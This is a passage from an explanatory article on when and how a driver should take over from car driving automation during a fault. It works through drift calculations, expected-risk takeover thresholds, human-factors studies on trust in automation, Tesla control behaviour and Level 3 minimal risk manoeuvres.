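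Both times are shorter than the 2.72-second average from the meta-analysis. The 1.14 seconds from manufacturers' records looks fast enough, but only just, and a first input doesn't stop the drift. By the time the driver steers, the car is already moving sideways and needs more room to stop doing so. If the pull accelerates the car sideways at a rate *a*, and the driver's correction begins after *T* seconds and then slows the sideways movement at a rate *b*, the furthest the car drifts is:

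*D* = ½*aT*² × (1 + *a*/*b*)

In the table below, *b* is 1 m/s², a fairly gentle correction. The car crosses the line if it drifts more than 0.875 metres.

| When the correction begins | Furthest drift at 0.5 m/s² | Furthest drift at 1.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.09 m | 0.25 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.38 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.14 s (average in manufacturers' records) | 0.49 m | 1.30 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.84 m | 2.25 m |
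| 2.72 s (average in the meta-analysis) | 2.77 m | 7.40 m |

To stay in the lane, the driver has to start steering within about 1.5 seconds for the weaker pull and 0.9 seconds for the stronger one. The last row shows that a driver who takes as long as the average participant can't rely on steering back in time, although a real car would probably hit something before it drifted seven metres.

The figures also show roughly how much it helps to have hands on the wheel. If reaching for it takes half a second, then with the weaker pull, a driver who would have started steering after 1 second starts after 1.5, and the car drifts 0.84 metres instead of 0.38. The extra drift takes up more than half of the room on that side. With the stronger pull, starting after 1 second instead of 0.5 takes the car across the line.

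Keeping hands on the wheel may also help because drivers can feel a fault through it. If lane centring starts to follow the wrong line, the wheel turns before the car has moved noticeably sideways. A driver holding the wheel can resist straight away, without waiting to see the car drift as a hands-off driver must.

The calculation assumes that the pull reaches full strength at once, and the driver has more time if it builds gradually. A sharper correction would stop the drift sooner, but on a damaged tyre it could start a skid.

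The driver in the motorway scene is better placed than most of the people in these experiments because they have already noticed the car pulling left twice. The participants were typically playing a game, watching a video or waiting for an alert, and timing began when something unexpected happened. If the driver takes hold of the wheel and checks the mirrors while lane centring is still keeping the car in its lane, they will have done much of what takes up the 2.72 seconds before they switch anything off. Applying the experiments' takeover times to this driver would exaggerate the risk of taking over.

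The results on the quality of control carry over better. A driver who feels a pull still doesn't know how the car will respond to the wheel, and even a prepared driver can steer too much for a damaged tyre. A driver who feels the pull but ignores it and leaves their hands in their lap also loses nearly all of the advantage, because they will have almost as much to do when lane centring reaches its limit as someone who never noticed.

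A Level 3 user who is watching a film on their phone when a front tyre bursts is in a situation much more like the experiments. If the burst accelerates the car sideways at 1.0 m/s², they have 1.3 seconds before it reaches the lane line. Few people could put down the phone, find the wheel and steer correctly in that time, so whether the car stays in its lane depends almost entirely on the automation.

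## Weighing the two choices with numbers

A driver who feels the car pull to the left has two risks to compare. The automation may lose control of the car, or the driver may take over and handle it worse than the automation would have. A common method is to calculate the expected value of each choice by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The choice with the lower total is better on average.

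Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, applied this method to the question of whether a designer should assign failure detection to a human or an automated system. Their criterion requires knowing how often each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and the probability of a failure.

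Whether the driver or the automation does better also depends on how often a pull comes from a real fault. Suppose a driver misses 30% of real faults and raises a false alarm over 5% of harmless pulls, while an automatic detector misses 10% and raises a false alarm over 20%. A miss carries a penalty of 10 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. If one pull in ten comes from a real fault, the detector does better, with an average penalty of 0.28 per pull against the driver's 0.35. If only one in fifty does, the driver does better, with 0.11 against the detector's 0.22, because more of the pulls are harmless and the detector raises false alarms over those four times as often.

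The driver in the motorway scene has a different decision to make, since something already seems to be wrong, but the same method works.

### When to take over

Let *p* be the probability that the automation will mishandle the fault before the car has safely stopped. If the automation would have handled the fault correctly, taking over adds a crash risk of *C*₁. If it would have mishandled the fault, leaving it on adds a crash risk of *C*₂.

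On average, the mistake of taking over needlessly costs (1 − *p*) × *C*₁, and the mistake of leaving the automation on costs *p* × *C*₂. The driver should take over if:

*p* × *C*₂ > (1 − *p*) × *C*₁

which rearranges to:

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

The crash risks in this example are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Driver takes over | Automation stays on | Added risk from the wrong choice |
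|---|---|---|---|
| Automation would cope | 5% | 2% | *C*₁ = 3 points |
| Automation would not cope | 4% | 20% | *C*₂ = 16 points |

The risk of driving by hand is slightly lower in the bottom row because some of the faults that the automation can't handle are in the automation itself. If lane centring has misread a lane marking, for example, the driver takes over a car with nothing else wrong with it. The risk with the automation on is 20% rather than 100% because the driver may still save the car after the automation fails.

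The threshold is 3 / (3 + 16), or about 16%. So this driver should take over if the automation has more than about a one in six chance of mishandling the fault, even if it will probably work correctly.

| Probability that the automation will mishandle the fault | Crash risk if the driver takes over | Crash risk if the automation stays on |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 16% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
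| 30% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 11.0% |

Only the ratio of *C*₁ to *C*₂ affects the threshold. If all four risks were ten times smaller, the threshold would still be 16%. The driver therefore needs to know only roughly how much worse one mistake is than the other, not the actual chance of a crash. Here, wrongly leaving the automation on is just over five times as bad as needlessly taking over.

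The example also treats all crashes as equally harmful. A late takeover may lead to worse crashes, because the car is more likely to be at full speed. Doubling *C*₂ to allow for this would lower the threshold to about 9%.

### A startled driver

Now suppose the driver is startled and has a 30% risk of crashing after taking over, whatever the fault. The other figures stay the same.

Leaving the automation on is now better at every value of *p*. Even if the automation is certain to mishandle the fault, the risk of leaving it on is 20%, which is less than the 30% risk of taking over. The formula gives a threshold of 28/18, or about 156%, which no probability can exceed.

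The threshold rises quickly from the calm driver to the startled one. This table assumes that driving by hand carries the same risk for both kinds of fault.

| Crash risk by hand | Take over if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 15% | 72% |
| 20% or more | Never |

Two drivers with identical cars, faults and information could therefore be right to make opposite choices, and the same driver might be right to choose differently a few seconds later. In the simulated tyre failures, forewarned drivers lost control much less often than surprised ones, so preparation may move a driver a long way up this table.

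The startled driver's 20% risk of crashing after the automation fails is probably too low, because someone who would crash 30% of the time by taking over now is unlikely to do better when lane centring suddenly cuts out. If that risk is 40% instead, *C*₂ becomes 10 points and the threshold falls to 74%. Leaving the automation on is still usually better, but not always.

The original numbers hold only if something improves while the automation is steering, such as the driver calming down or the car slowing. A startled driver who leaves the automation on and does nothing else benefits much less from the delay.

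### What a few seconds of preparation are worth

If the startled driver can calm down and get ready in three seconds while the automation stays on, the risk of driving by hand falls from 30% to about 5%.

Those seconds also provide information. The driver can check whether the wheel is turning against the pull or with it.

Suppose *p* is 20%. If the automation is going to mishandle the fault, the driver has an 80% chance of noticing a bad sign in those few seconds, such as the wheel turning towards the lane line. If the automation is going to cope, the driver still has a 10% chance of thinking they see one.

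Out of 1,000 such pulls, the automation would mishandle 200, and the driver would see a bad sign in 160 of them. It would cope with the other 800, and the driver would see a bad sign in 80 of those. So a bad sign raises *p* from 20% to 160/240, or 67%, and the driver should take over. Without a bad sign, *p* falls to 40/760, or about 5%, and the driver should leave the automation on.

The drawback is that the automation may disengage before the driver is ready. In the table, this happens within three seconds in a quarter of the cases the automation would mishandle, and the crash risk is then 20%.

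| Choice when *p* is 20% | Risk if the automation would cope | Risk if it would not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startled driver takes over at once | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Ready driver takes over at once | 5% | 4% | 4.8% |
| Driver leaves the automation on throughout | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Driver prepares for three seconds, then chooses | 2.3% | 10.4% | 3.9% |

In the bottom row, the 2.3% includes the few needless takeovers that follow a false sign. The 10.4% includes both early drop-outs and cases where the driver sees no bad sign and leaves the automation on too long. Preparing still has the lowest overall risk. If an early drop-out carried the startled driver's 30% risk, that overall risk would rise only to 4.4%.

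A driver who is already holding the wheel and knows where the other cars are gains only information by waiting. Waiting is worthwhile unless the chance of an early drop-out, among the faults the automation would mishandle, exceeds about 59%. That chance is probably small with a slow puncture. But most of the danger from a burst tyre may come in the first second, so waiting three seconds to learn more makes little sense.

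The wait also has to be short. If a failing system has a 10% chance of dropping out in each second, the chance that it drops out is 27% within three seconds and 65% within ten. Most of what the driver learns by waiting may come in the first three seconds. If the wheel is already turning towards the next lane when the driver takes hold of it, they have the information they were waiting for.

### Faults that are hard for both

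The calm driver's risk when driving manually was about the same whether or not the automation could handle the malfunction. This is reasonable for a misread lane marking, but many vehicle faults make the car harder to control for both the driver and the automation.

After a front tyre bursts, the driver has to steer against the same pull that lane centring would, with the same damaged tyre. A failed power-steering motor also affects both the driver and lane centring.

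If the driver's risk by hand with a fault like this is 15% instead of 4%, *C*₂ falls to 5 points and the threshold rises from 16% to 38%. If the risk by hand is 4% but lane centring is following the wrong line, so that leaving it on carries a 50% risk, *C*₂ is 46 points and the threshold is only 6%.

This is why it matters so much whether the automation is causing the pull or resisting it. Even if a driver thinks the automation has the same chance of failing in both cases, say 20%, they should take over in the first case and leave it on in the second.

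A strong pull is hard to interpret. It makes lane centring more likely to reach its limit, which is a reason to take over, but it also makes the car harder to steer by hand, which is a reason not to hurry. If lane centring is about to reach its limit, the driver will have to steer anyway, and it is better to start while there is still room to correct a mistake. Slowing down gently would help in either case, so the driver doesn't need to estimate *p* first.

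### Trust and self-confidence

Drivers don't have these numbers, but they have opinions of the automation and of their own driving. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) is about how such opinions affect people's use of automation. Lee and Neville Moray published an article with the same title in 1994.

Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could use three automatic controllers or do the work by hand. In general, they used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and took manual control when they trusted themselves more. Trust and self-confidence, together with each person's bias, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the three controllers.

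This is fairly close to the comparison in the threshold rule, with trust replacing the risk with the automation on and self-confidence replacing the risk of manual control. According to *Understanding Is Key*, participants used the automation when they couldn't manage the plant by hand, for instance during faults, even though it was unreliable. This is roughly what the startled-driver example recommends.

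But a person can follow this pattern and still choose badly if their trust or self-confidence is wrong. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* suggests measuring the risk of automation as the proportion of tasks that fail while it is on, and the risk of manual control in the same way. Drivers can roughly estimate both figures from experience, but nearly all of that experience comes from driving an undamaged car. Ten years without a crash may make a driver very confident about steering with a burst tyre, though they have never done it.

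*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people also often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, possibly because they expect it to be flawless and react strongly when it isn't. A driver who remembers one bad swerve may put *p* at 40% when it should be 10%, and take over too readily. The paper also cites a finding that automation can be worse than no help once its reliability falls below about 70–75%. That figure comes from research on decision aids and shouldn't replace the driver's threshold, which depends on how bad each mistake would be.

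Low self-confidence can cause the opposite error. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched images for mines with an automatic detector. When it gave many false alarms, they were less confident and less accurate than in a later session without it. They may have responded by relying on the detector instead of checking the images properly. Telling people how many false alarms to expect didn't significantly improve their detection, so publishing a reliability figure for lane centring may not be enough to make drivers choose well.

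Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, found that people's trust fell both when the automation made a mistake and when they disagreed with it and it was right. The second case could easily arise with lane centring, which may hold the steering wheel off-centre to correct for a soft tyre. A driver who hasn't noticed the tyre may see only the off-centre wheel and switch off the automation, even though it is steering correctly.

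### Managing faults under time pressure

Moray, Inagaki and Itoh tested whether people or automation should respond to faults when time is short, and published a journal article on the subject in 2000. Inagaki's chapter in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999) describes an experiment by the three researchers.

Thirty computer science students ran a simulated central-heating plant. They had to keep the temperature of an apartment block close to a target and also deal with damaged pipes. The right response was to send a repair crew if a pipe was leaking and had lost some of its flow, or to shut down the plant if a pipe had broken and lost all of it. The computer displayed a flashing light at the fault and a message identifying it as a leak or a break. These messages were right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group.

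Each student worked in two modes. In the manual mode, the computer gave warnings and advice but took no action without a command. In the adaptive mode, it could also send the crew or shut down the plant on its own.

The manual mode had far more accidents, such as a pump running dry or water flooding the floor. But unnecessary shutdowns became more common as the messages became less reliable, and Inagaki concluded that human controllers were needed to avoid them. People also lost less water than the adaptive system when faults were small, especially if the messages were reliable. The adaptive system did better with severe faults, whether or not the messages were reliable.

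A leak is a little like a slow puncture, and a broken pipe is a little like a burst tyre. The result suggests that a person's judgement is most useful when there is time to use it, and that quick automatic action is more useful when a fault is severe, even if the automation sometimes gets it wrong. That fits the drop-out calculation. But the students managing the heating plant didn't have to steer, and the automation had a clear action for each fault, whereas ordinary lane centring has none for a burst tyre.

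### Who should decide during a take-off

When an engine fails as the aircraft accelerates along the runway, pilots must choose under even more pressure whether to continue the take-off or abort it. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, estimates that they have only one or two seconds to recognise the warning, understand the situation, decide, and begin to stop the aircraft if necessary.

The standard rule is that pilots abort a take-off below a certain speed, called V1, and continue once they have reached it. V1 depends on such things as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. According to Inagaki's chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua, pilots abort about one take-off in 3,000, and one in 1,000 of those ends with the aircraft overrunning the runway. In 58% of the overruns, the pilots aborted above V1. Pilots could have avoided 80% of the overruns by continuing or by using the correct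 stopping technique.

Inagaki built a probability model to find out whether a pilot or an automated system should make this decision. In the model, the warning may be false. The pilot needs time to respond, and may misjudge whether the warning is correct or be unable to tell. A pilot who can't tell may assume either that the engine has failed or that it is working. Wrong and late decisions lead to losses that depend on the situation, and Inagaki compared the average loss when the pilot decides with the average loss when the automation does.

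When the warning came far below V1, leaving the decision to the pilot was better. Closer to V1, the better choice depended on the circumstances. When the warning came too late for either the pilot or the automation to begin stopping by V1, the automation was better because it would always continue the take-off, whereas the pilot might not realise that it was too late to abort. If the pilot couldn't tell whether the warning was true, distrusting it had a lower expected cost than trusting it.

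In a mathematical analysis from 2000, Inagaki concludes that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. This result is only as reliable as its assumptions.

A clearer message can also help. After an "Engine failure" message, a pilot should abort the takeoff in some cases and continue in others. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in experiments that a display with a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better. But Inagaki reports that improving the display alone didn't make people's decisions as accurate as shifting authority between them and the automation did. A car could similarly tell the driver to hold the wheel and slow down, instead of displaying only "steering assist unavailable", though these experiments don't show how motorists would respond.

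Car drivers are also much less prepared than pilots. Inagaki points out that they may be poorly trained and may not fully understand their car's automation. They have nothing like V1, a figure worked out in advance that turns a hard decision into a quick check.

### Can a driver use a rule like this in seconds?

One objection is that nobody can do this arithmetic while a car drifts towards the next lane. Inagaki quotes a related point by William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, that people are most likely to need help from automation when they are too busy to manage it. Tiredness may make this worse. In an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur that Inagaki describes, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to use it.

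I think this is a good reason not to calculate on the motorway, but a driver can choose a simple rule beforehand, just as pilots calculate V1 before takeoff. For example, the rule could be to take hold of the wheel at the first unexplained pull, and to take over at once if the wheel is turning the car out of its lane.

The lack of good data is a more serious objection. Reasonable changes to the illustrative risks moved the threshold from 6% to 38%, and a driver who feels a slight pull can't reliably tell a 10% chance of failure from a 30% one. However, mistakes close to the threshold add little risk. In the first example, the two choices differ by only about one percentage point when *p* is 10%, and by less when it is 20%. The difference becomes large when *p* is high, but the signs are then more likely to be obvious. Drivers who misjudge their own ability can add much more risk, as in the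 example of the startled driver, whose takeover raised it by more than 20 points.

Some people would also choose not to minimise the average. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria, and a cautious driver might prefer to avoid the worst possible outcome. In the first example, the worst risk is 5% by hand and 20% with the automation on, so this driver would always take over. This rule doesn't require an estimate of *p*, but it means taking over even when the automation is almost certain to handle the problem. A driver who did this for every gust of wind would take many small risks for very little benefit.

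Finally, the rule assumes the driver decides only once. A driver who leaves the automation on can still take over a second later, but after taking over a damaged car may not be able to switch it back on. This favours waiting when the fault is developing slowly, but only if the driver keeps checking. Someone who left lane centring on because they thought it had a 90% chance of handling the fault should abandon that estimate as soon as the car starts to drift.

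## How to take over, and when to let the car finish stopping

A driver taking over has to do it in a sensible order. In a Tesla, for example, pressing the brake also switches off the automatic steering, so if the driver brakes before taking hold of the wheel, nobody is steering.

### The steps, and the reason for each

These steps suit a fault that allows a few seconds, like the pull in the motorway scene.

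1. Hold the wheel with both hands, at the angle it already has. Lane centring may be holding it a few degrees to the right against a soft tyre. A driver who straightens the wheel while taking over removes that correction and lets the car go left.
2. Check the lane ahead, then the mirrors. The automation is still steering, so this is the safest moment to glance away. The driver needs to know what is alongside in case the car moves sideways, and what is behind before slowing down.
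3. Switch off both the steering and the speed control on purpose. A nudge of the wheel may cancel only one of them. The pull will reach the driver's hands at this moment, so the grip has to come first.
4. Hold the car straight for a second or two. The driver doesn't yet know how the damaged car responds, and small corrections on a straight path are the least risky way to find out.
5. Slow down before turning. The sideways grip that a given path requires rises with the square of the speed, so at 50 km/h it is about a fifth of what it is at 110 km/h. In NHTSA's simulated tyre failures, nearly all the drivers who braked first kept control.
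6. Signal, and leave the lane in one gradual movement. If the sideways acceleration never exceeds 1 m/s², moving over by one 3.6-metre lane takes about four seconds.
7. Stop clear of the traffic if possible, with the hazard lights on. A soft tyre or a dragging brake usually gets worse with distance.
8. Leave the automation off, even if the car offers it again. The offer may mean only that the cameras are working. If a tyre was at fault, lane centring would start hiding the pull again, and if the automation was at fault, nobody has repaired it.

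The order changes if the wheel is turning the car out of its lane. In that case, the driver should immediately hold the wheel against the turn and check the mirrors afterwards. A burst tyre also leaves no time for the early steps, so the driver has to hold the wheel, steer straight and let the car slow down.

Slowing down can also be dangerous, because a car crawling along the middle lane may be hit from behind. If a tyre is soft but still holding the car up, it makes sense to slow to the speed of the lorries, move into the slow lane, and lose the rest of the speed there.

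### How hard to brake

The steps stay much the same from fault to fault, but the braking doesn't.

| Fault | Braking | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Burst or peeling tyre | Lightly, and never suddenly | Very small movements until the car is slow |
| Dragging brake | Lightly, because the pull may grow | Against the pull, more so while braking |
| Weak or failed brakes | As hard as necessary, by every available means | Normal, towards open space |
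| Lost power steering | Normal | Much heavier than usual |
| Lane centring following the wrong line | Only as the traffic requires | Normal once the automation is off |

The standard advice for a burst tyre is to hold the wheel firmly, ease off the accelerator and let the car roll to a stop, keeping off the brake at first. The instructions in NHTSA's simulator study called for gradual braking instead, but both rule out hard braking. Braking and cornering share a tyre's limited grip, so hard braking leaves less to keep the car straight.

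In some electric cars, easing off the accelerator triggers regenerative braking, in which the motor acts as a generator and slows the car. Tesla's *Autosteer*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, warns that the car also brakes this way, rather than coasting, when the automatic steering cancels. A driver with a damaged tyre can soften the braking by resting a foot on the accelerator as the automation goes off and then releasing it slowly.

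If the brakes are failing and the pedal sinks, the usual advice is to pump the pedal to rebuild pressure, change down a gear, and apply the parking brake gradually so that the rear wheels don't lock. Leaving adaptive cruise control on doesn't help, because it uses the same brakes.

After a power-steering failure, the driver can slow down normally, but the steering wheel gets even heavier as the car slows, and turning it at walking pace may take both arms. The driver should pick a stopping place that needs little steering and do most of the turning before the car slows to walking pace.

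### What the pedals and the wheel switch off

Tesla's Autosteer is a Level 2 system that always runs together with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, the company's adaptive cruise control. On many cars the owner can choose whether one press of a button on the steering wheel starts both (the "Single Click" setting) or whether Autosteer needs a second press ("Double Click"). The setting also determines what happens when the driver takes the wheel. Steering by hand cancels both systems with Single Click, but with Double Click it cancels only Autosteer and leaves cruise control on.

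UN Regulation 157 sets out which driver actions must end the automation in Level 3 cars. Karakaya (2024) summarises them in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich. Steering ends the automation if it exceeds a threshold for both force and duration. Pressing a pedal ends it if the driver is also holding the wheel. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, holding the wheel while visibly paying attention can be enough.

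| System | Brake pedal | Steering by hand | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autosteer, Double Click | Cancels steering and cruise | Cancels steering only | Raises the speed until released |
| Tesla Autosteer, Single Click | Cancels steering and cruise | Cancels both | Raises the speed until released |
| Level 3 under Regulation 157 | Ends the automation if the person holds the wheel | Ends it above a threshold | Ends it if the person holds the wheel |

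Tesla's more capable system, FSD (Supervised), also disengages when the driver brakes or takes over the steering. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists two other ways to disengage it: pressing the right scroll wheel and, in cars with a gear stalk, moving the stalk up.

Drivers can't assume any of this about GM's Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise or any other make's system. Some lane-centring systems only pause while the driver steers, and start again when the driver stops steering. Before relying on a system, drivers should look up whether braking cancels the automated steering, whether steering cancels the cruise control, and whether either comes back on by itself.

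A driver who is taking over can trigger the automation by accident. On a Tesla set to Single Click, pressing the right scroll button starts Autosteer and pressing it again cancels it, so a flustered driver who presses twice may turn it back on. In a Tesla with Auto Lane Change, a driver who signals while Autosteer is on is telling the car to change lanes by itself, which the driver may not want with a failing tyre at 110 km/h. The list of steps therefore puts the signal after the takeover.

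### Half a takeover

Suppose the driver of the pulling car has chosen Double Click. They feel the pull, turn the wheel, hear the chime as Autosteer turns off, and believe they have full control. But the car is still holding its speed at 110 km/h, so if they now steer onto the hard shoulder, they will enter it at that speed.

Traffic-Aware Cruise Control returns to its set speed whenever it detects no vehicle ahead. If the car has been following a lorry at 90 km/h with the speed set to 110, it may accelerate as soon as the driver steers out from behind the lorry, when a damaged tyre has the least grip to spare. Pressing the brake would end the cruise control, but a driver who has been told not to brake after a tyre failure may be reluctant to do so. Pressing the scroll button is better here because it ends the cruise control with only regenerative braking.

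The opposite mistake is to lose the steering help by braking. Lane centring can hide a slow puncture by steering against the pull. If a tyre-pressure warning appears, the driver may sensibly touch the brake, which cancels the lane centring and leaves them to hold the car against the full pull, perhaps with only one hand on the wheel. A dragging brake is worse, because pressing the pedal also strengthens the pull.

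A driver can avoid both mistakes by first slowing the car through the automation. Rolling the right scroll wheel down lowers the set speed and leaves Autosteer on. The car may take a few seconds to reach the new speed, which gives the driver time for the first two steps. Following the same path takes about half as much sideways grip at 80 km/h as at 110 km/h. This method works only while lane centring is steering the right way.

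Drivers may also be used to a different car. In NHTSA's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025), an owner who had driven a 2021 Model Y for 59,000 miles reported a change in the controls as a safety issue after four days with a new one. In the old car, overriding the steering left cruise control on, while the new car starts cruise and lane keeping with a single selection. One complaint can't show how many drivers the change confuses, but after that many miles a driver is used to what the old car does. An older Tesla Model 3 manual also stated that even slight turning force on the wheel cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control on.

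Autosteer also cancels on its own when automatic emergency braking operates, so a driver relying on it to hold the car straight against a pull may lose it just as the car brakes hard.

Some functions stay active after a full takeover, and the driver may mistake their effects for the fault. Tesla's *Lane Assist* describes a setting that applies corrective steering between 64 and 145 km/h when the car drifts towards the edge of the road. A driver steering a damaged car towards the hard shoulder could feel this as a new pull in the other direction. The setting doesn't operate below 64 km/h, which is another reason to slow down first. Emergency braking also remains available, but Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist* lists several things that stop it, including turning the wheel sharply and pressing and then releasing the brake. A driver who needs the car to keep braking should therefore hold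 the pedal down.

### Cars that resist a takeover

The driver of a Level 2 car can normally end the automation at any moment. To reduce the risk of a crash, SAE International lets manufacturers of Level 4 and 5 cars delay or refuse a takeover after a failure. The reasoning is that the car can reach a safe stop by itself, so a startled passenger who grabs the wheel can only add risk. This argument is sound as long as the car can still reach that stop despite the fault.

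In September 2026 Tesla announced Automatic Collision Evasion, which switches on FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system, while a person is driving by hand (Electrek, *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*). According to Teslarati (2026), it does this when a frontal collision is imminent and braking alone may not prevent it, or when the driver seems inattentive or seems to have switched FSD off by accident. The car then steers, brakes or accelerates to avoid the hazard. During the manoeuvre the accelerator pedal does nothing, light braking does not cancel the manoeuvre, and the driver has to steer firmly to take back control.

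Gear Live (2026), relaying the website Not a Tesla App, makes the slightly stronger claim that pressing the brake adds to the deceleration but never cancels the manoeuvre. This account of the brake rests on press reports. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), do not mention the pedals and refer owners to the manual. They do confirm that the feature can engage if FSD "may have been unintentionally disengaged".

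A driver who feels FSD steering the wrong way might cancel it with a small, quick correction, which could also look accidental. If the software misjudges the correction, it turns the automation back on just after the driver has switched it off. Nobody has published how often this happens. Teslarati describes an owner's video in which FSD re-engaged as the car was about to hit a kerb, which delighted the owner, but one success is little evidence of how often FSD re-engages by mistake. Electrek points out that Tesla had not explained how the system decides that steering is safer than braking, or whether owners can turn the feature off.

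The required response is also difficult with a bad tyre, because the driver has to steer hard in a car that needs gentle steering. However, a driver who pushes firmly against a wheel that FSD is turning can keep it almost still. If the driver is still pushing when the system lets go, the wheel could turn sharply, so they should be ready to relax their arms at once.

The reported conditions limit when this problem can arise. The feature needs Tesla's newer onboard computer and an active FSD purchase or subscription. Teslarati reports that the car makes the evasive manoeuvre for frontal collisions only on highways, below 85 mph (137 km/h) and on a surface that isn't slippery. Notebookcheck adds that the steering system must be working, which should rule out a car with a failed steering motor, though a car with a soft tyre might well still qualify.

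### When the car is already stopping

The steps so far are for taking over from automation that would otherwise keep driving. If the car has begun a minimal risk manoeuvre, it is already bringing itself to a stop, which is the purpose of the last steps, and the driver has to decide whether to interrupt it.

Under Regulation 157 the stop is fairly gentle. According to Karakaya, the car may slow at no more than 4 m/s², about half of what most cars can manage on a dry road. An unanswered takeover request escalates within 4 seconds, and the whole sequence, including the ten-second wait, takes about 14 seconds from 60 km/h and 19 seconds from 130 km/h. If the car can skip the wait because of a severe vehicle failure, it needs at least 7.6 seconds and 117 metres to stop from 110 km/h.

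Most people intervene before the automation finishes stopping the car. Karakaya put 56 drivers in a moving simulator, where the automation stopped the car twice for an obstacle ahead, once in its own lane and once on the hard shoulder. The automation announced each stop beforehand and worked perfectly, but about 64% of the drivers intervened in at least one of the stops, on average 6 seconds after the announcement. In a later experiment with 36 drivers, about 73% did so, after roughly 4 seconds.

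The drivers intervened mainly because they wanted a different manoeuvre. When the lane to the left was free, 96% of them in one experiment and all of them in the other pulled out to overtake the obstacle. Nobody in either experiment chose to stop in their own lane. In the first experiment, some drivers failed to notice traffic coming up behind them on the left, and four had crashes that would not have happened if they had not intervened.

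Karakaya tested whether partly blocking the driver's inputs would help. For some of the 56 drivers, the pedals did nothing and the steering wheel resisted strongly. They intervened about as often as drivers with all three controls working, but had more crashes and near misses in total. Some of them forced the wheel round and ended up in the next lane, unable to brake or accelerate. Karakaya concludes that a manufacturer who wants to block the driver has to block every control, including the steering wheel, which requires a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels.

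Giving drivers information worked better. In the experiment with 36 drivers, a display projected onto the view ahead showed whether the next lane was occupied and recommended what to do. With a basic display, 70% of drivers went left despite traffic in that lane, and they either braked until a gap opened or misjudged the gap and hit another vehicle. With the recommendations, 21% went left. Drivers who saw the recommendations were no less likely to intervene, but they chose better manoeuvres when they did.

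Knowing that the car can stop itself may make people slower to get ready to take over. Karakaya describes an experiment by Ichinose, Zhou, Saito and Itoh in which every driver had to take over before some roadworks. Three of the 14 drivers who had heard that their car could perform a minimal risk manoeuvre crashed, compared with one of the 14 who had not, though a difference of two drivers could easily be chance.

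These results may not apply directly to a tyre failure. The cars in Karakaya's study stopped because something was blocking the lane, and the drivers wanted to get round it. Drivers whose own car is failing have nothing to overtake, so fewer might swerve left. But the simulated cars had four good tyres and started from 80 km/h, and the same swerve from 110 km/h on a burst tyre would be far more dangerous. The participants were mostly young men, and Karakaya did not test a manoeuvre that goes wrong.

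### When to interrupt the stop

I think the default should be to let the car finish stopping. In terms of the threshold rule, braking in a straight line is evidence that the car can cope, while a person who has just looked up from a film has a high risk of crashing if they take over. The car is also slowing, so even a necessary takeover will be easier a little later. A person with a legal duty to respond can often start by looking up and checking where the other cars are.

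The main argument against letting the car finish stopping is that it may stop in its own lane. In another experiment, Karakaya had 35 people drive near automated cars that stopped in front of them or in the next lane. They coped best when the automated car stopped on the hard shoulder and worst when it stopped in its own lane, which was even harder for them than when it swerved out to the left as a human driver might. So an in-lane stop avoids the risk that the occupants will steer badly, but leaves them at risk of being hit from behind.

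If the car is stopping in the slow lane beside a clear hard shoulder, the driver may well be right to take over. Braking at 4 m/s², the car takes nearly 5 seconds to slow from 110 to 40 km/h, which gives the driver time to check the mirror and the shoulder before taking over and steering across. They can't wait much longer, because moving over gently at 40 km/h takes about 40 metres, and at that braking rate the car would stop in only 15. The driver also has to ease off the braking themselves, since the automation's braking ends when they take over.

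Reaching the shoulder is harder from the middle lane because the driver has to cross a lane of faster traffic in a slow and possibly damaged car. Karakaya did not test this, but recommends that automated cars avoid stopping in the middle or outer lanes, where the difference in speed is greatest, and instead give the driver more time to take over. A driver who sees a clear gap early should probably use it, but otherwise is better off staying in the lane with the hazard lights on.

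Intervening is also warranted when the manoeuvre is visibly failing, such as when the car steers towards a barrier or another vehicle, drifts out of its lane as it brakes, or stops braking while still moving fast. In these cases the automation is no longer safer than the driver, and the driver should steer first.

At other levels of automation, a driver can get ready by holding the wheel and watching the road while the automation carries on. At Level 3, doing both during a minimal risk manoeuvre under Regulation 157 can count as taking over, so a driver who only wanted to be prepared may find that the car has stopped braking and that they now have to drive. It is safer to look first, with hands close to the wheel but not on it, and to take hold only with the intention of driving. The car may still block an input that it detects would cause an imminent collision.

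Once the car has stopped, the urge to drive on is also a hazard. Most of the drivers in Karakaya's study who had let the automation stop the car pulled out to the left from a standstill and drove slowly up the middle lane, although they could have passed the obstacle on the hard shoulder. If the car has stopped in a live lane and can still move, the driver should wait for a gap and move slowly onto the shoulder. If it is already on the shoulder, it should stay there until someone has found out what is wrong with it.

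## Accidents and test records on both sides

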